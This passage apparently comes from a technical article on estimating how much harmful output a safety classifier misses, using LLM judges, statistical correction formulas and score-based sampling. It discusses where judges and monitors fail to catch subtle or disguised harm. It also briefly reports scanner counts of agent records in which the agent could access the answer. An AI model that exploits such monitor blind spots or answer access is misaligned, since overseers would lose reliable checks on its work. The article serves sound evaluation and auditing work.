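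The other option is to measure the judge's sensitivity on known harmful examples. If the judge recognises 80 of 100 known examples and finds 80 harmful outputs among those the classifier passed, the classifier missed about 100. Allowing for error in both numbers, it missed at most about 128, a miss rate of 12% or less. Experts would have to read about 10,000 outputs for this estimate. Random sampling would require them to read hundreds of thousands to estimate elusion (the share of passed outputs that are harmful) to within a fifth of its true value.

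This is well worth doing if the judge recognises the harm the classifier missed as often as it recognises the known examples. It may not, because a harmful output that the classifier missed may be subtle, unusual or disguised, and the judge can miss it for the same reasons.

The scanner results contain a small example. GPT-5.4 caught 52 of the 62 records in which the agent could access the answer. Claude caught 31 of those 52, or 60%, but only one of the ten that GPT-5.4 missed. Over all four flaws, Claude caught 56% of the violations that GPT-5.4 caught and three of the 18 that GPT-5.4 missed. The gap is large, although 18 is a small number and these are raw counts from a sample that overrepresents flagged records.

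Suppose the judge in the invented example still recognises 80 of the 100 known examples but only ten of the 100 outputs that the classifier missed. Experts find those ten, estimate 12 or 13 misses in total, and report an upper limit of about 20, or a miss rate of at most 2%. The true miss rate is 10%, and the classifier appears better the more harm both it and the judge overlook.

Measuring the judge on harmful examples that the classifier passed would reduce this problem, but a good classifier passes few of them. The dedicated HarmBench classifier that Gao tested missed about 7 of 270 harmful responses. At that rate, an operator would need about 3,800 labelled harmful examples to collect 100 misses. Using a different model for the judge should also help. Mohl and colleagues found that two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other much more than GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude, so a second run of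 the same model adds less new information than a run of a different one.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far, experts have checked every output that the judge flagged. Several recent papers try to avoid this by correcting the judge's total instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the terms of an audit, it is

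*e* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

where *p* is the share of passed outputs that the judge flags, *q*₁ is the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ is its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. For the judge in the invented example, with 100 misses:

1. The judge flags 80% of the 0.01% of outputs that are harmful and 1% of the rest, so *p* is 1.0079%.
2. The numerator is 0.010079 + 0.99 − 1, or 0.000079.
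3. The denominator is 0.99 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.79.
4. Dividing gives an elusion of 0.01%, which is correct.

The formula is accurate when the operator knows the judge's exact error rates, but in practice experts have to estimate them from labelled examples. If the true false-alarm rate is 1% and they estimate it at 0.99%, the estimated elusion rises from 0.01% to 0.023%. If they estimate it at 1.01%, the estimated elusion falls below zero. To keep the resulting error in elusion within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, they would have to label about six million harmless outputs, six times as many outputs as the classifier passed.

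Lee and colleagues show that once the judge has read enough outputs, the width of the confidence interval depends only on the number of human-labelled examples, so having the judge read more doesn't help. They present this as a convenience because it lets people plan their labelling, and a few hundred labels can be enough when failures are common. But when harm is rare, even a million judge verdicts can't make up for having too few expert labels.

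Labelled harmful examples are a smaller part of the expense. With 100 of them, uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity changes the estimate by only about a tenth of its value in either direction. The formula does need some, because without any the sensitivity could be anything. They don't have to come from the passed outputs, because the formula holds even if harm is much more common in the labelled set than in deployment, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues regard this tolerance as an advantage over rival methods. An operator can therefore use harmful examples from a test set, but must again assume that they resemble the missed harm.

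In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. People label a small random set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The judge then grades a large set, and the system passes if the judge flags few enough outputs, with an extra margin for uncertainty about the judge. The paper's opening synthetic example uses a 25% limit on the failure rate, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

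The paper also shows when this test is more likely than one that uses only human labels to pass a good system. Suppose the true failure rate is half the limit and the judge's sensitivity is 90%. With a limit of 25%, the judge improves the test if it wrongly flags fewer than about 5% of good outputs. With a limit of 0.1%, it must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.02%, or one in 4,400. At that lower limit, a judge with a sensitivity below 80% wouldn't help even if it never wrongly flagged a good output.

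Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. If reviewers find no harm in a sample of passed outputs, the operator can't run the test at all, because there are no harmful outputs on which to measure the judge's sensitivity.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses shortages of labels. Its method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within plausible limits. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence.

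But the limits come from the same human labels. With no labelled harmful outputs, the method's usual range for the judge's sensitivity would be 12.5% to 87.5%, just the middle 75% of its uniform prior. Shen and colleagues also find that, when failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-alarm rate matters far more than a wrong limit on sensitivity. By their formula, it matters about 10,000 times as much at an elusion of 0.01%.

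Another formula in the paper gives a limit on how much a judge can help when people estimate its error rates from a random labelled sample. However many outputs the judge reads, it can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. The paper cites earlier work showing that several leading correction methods have the same variance in large samples, so the limit isn't specific to one of them. The table applies the formula to judges with a sensitivity of 80%.

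| Share of outputs that are harmful | Largest cut in variance if the judge wrongly flags 1% | If it wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 77% |
| 1% | 35% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 6% |

At a harm rate of 10%, either judge can replace most of the human labels. In the bottom row, adding a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate to 30,000 expert reviews provides about as much information as 200 more reviews. The formula assumes large samples, so it is only a guide when reviewers expect to find about three harmful outputs, but the judges clearly help less when harm is rarer.

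All of these methods need labelled harmful examples, and when harm is rare they also need a very large number of labelled harmless ones. Having experts check every flag removes the second need, because the judge and the experts together then raise no false alarms, assuming the experts never mistake a harmless output for a harmful one. The largest possible reduction in variance rises from 0.6% to about 80%. In the invented example, checking every flag takes about 10,060 reviews, which is a much better use of expert time than labelling millions of harmless outputs to refine a correction.

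### Sampling by score

An operator can also use a classifier's scores to choose which outputs experts read. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to score Reddit comments, sorted the comments into eight bins by score, and labelled 50 from each as a pilot. They calculated that estimating the share of personal attacks would take 15% to 42% fewer reviews than with simple random sampling, depending on the community, if reviewers concentrated on the bins where the pilot showed the most uncertainty. A poor scoring classifier reduces the number of reviews saved but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label a random sample from every bin. Personal attacks were common enough in these communities for the pilots to find some. At an elusion of 0.01%, a pilot of 400 outputs spread over eight equal bins would contain any harm only about 4% of the time, so the operator would usually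 learn nothing about where to look.
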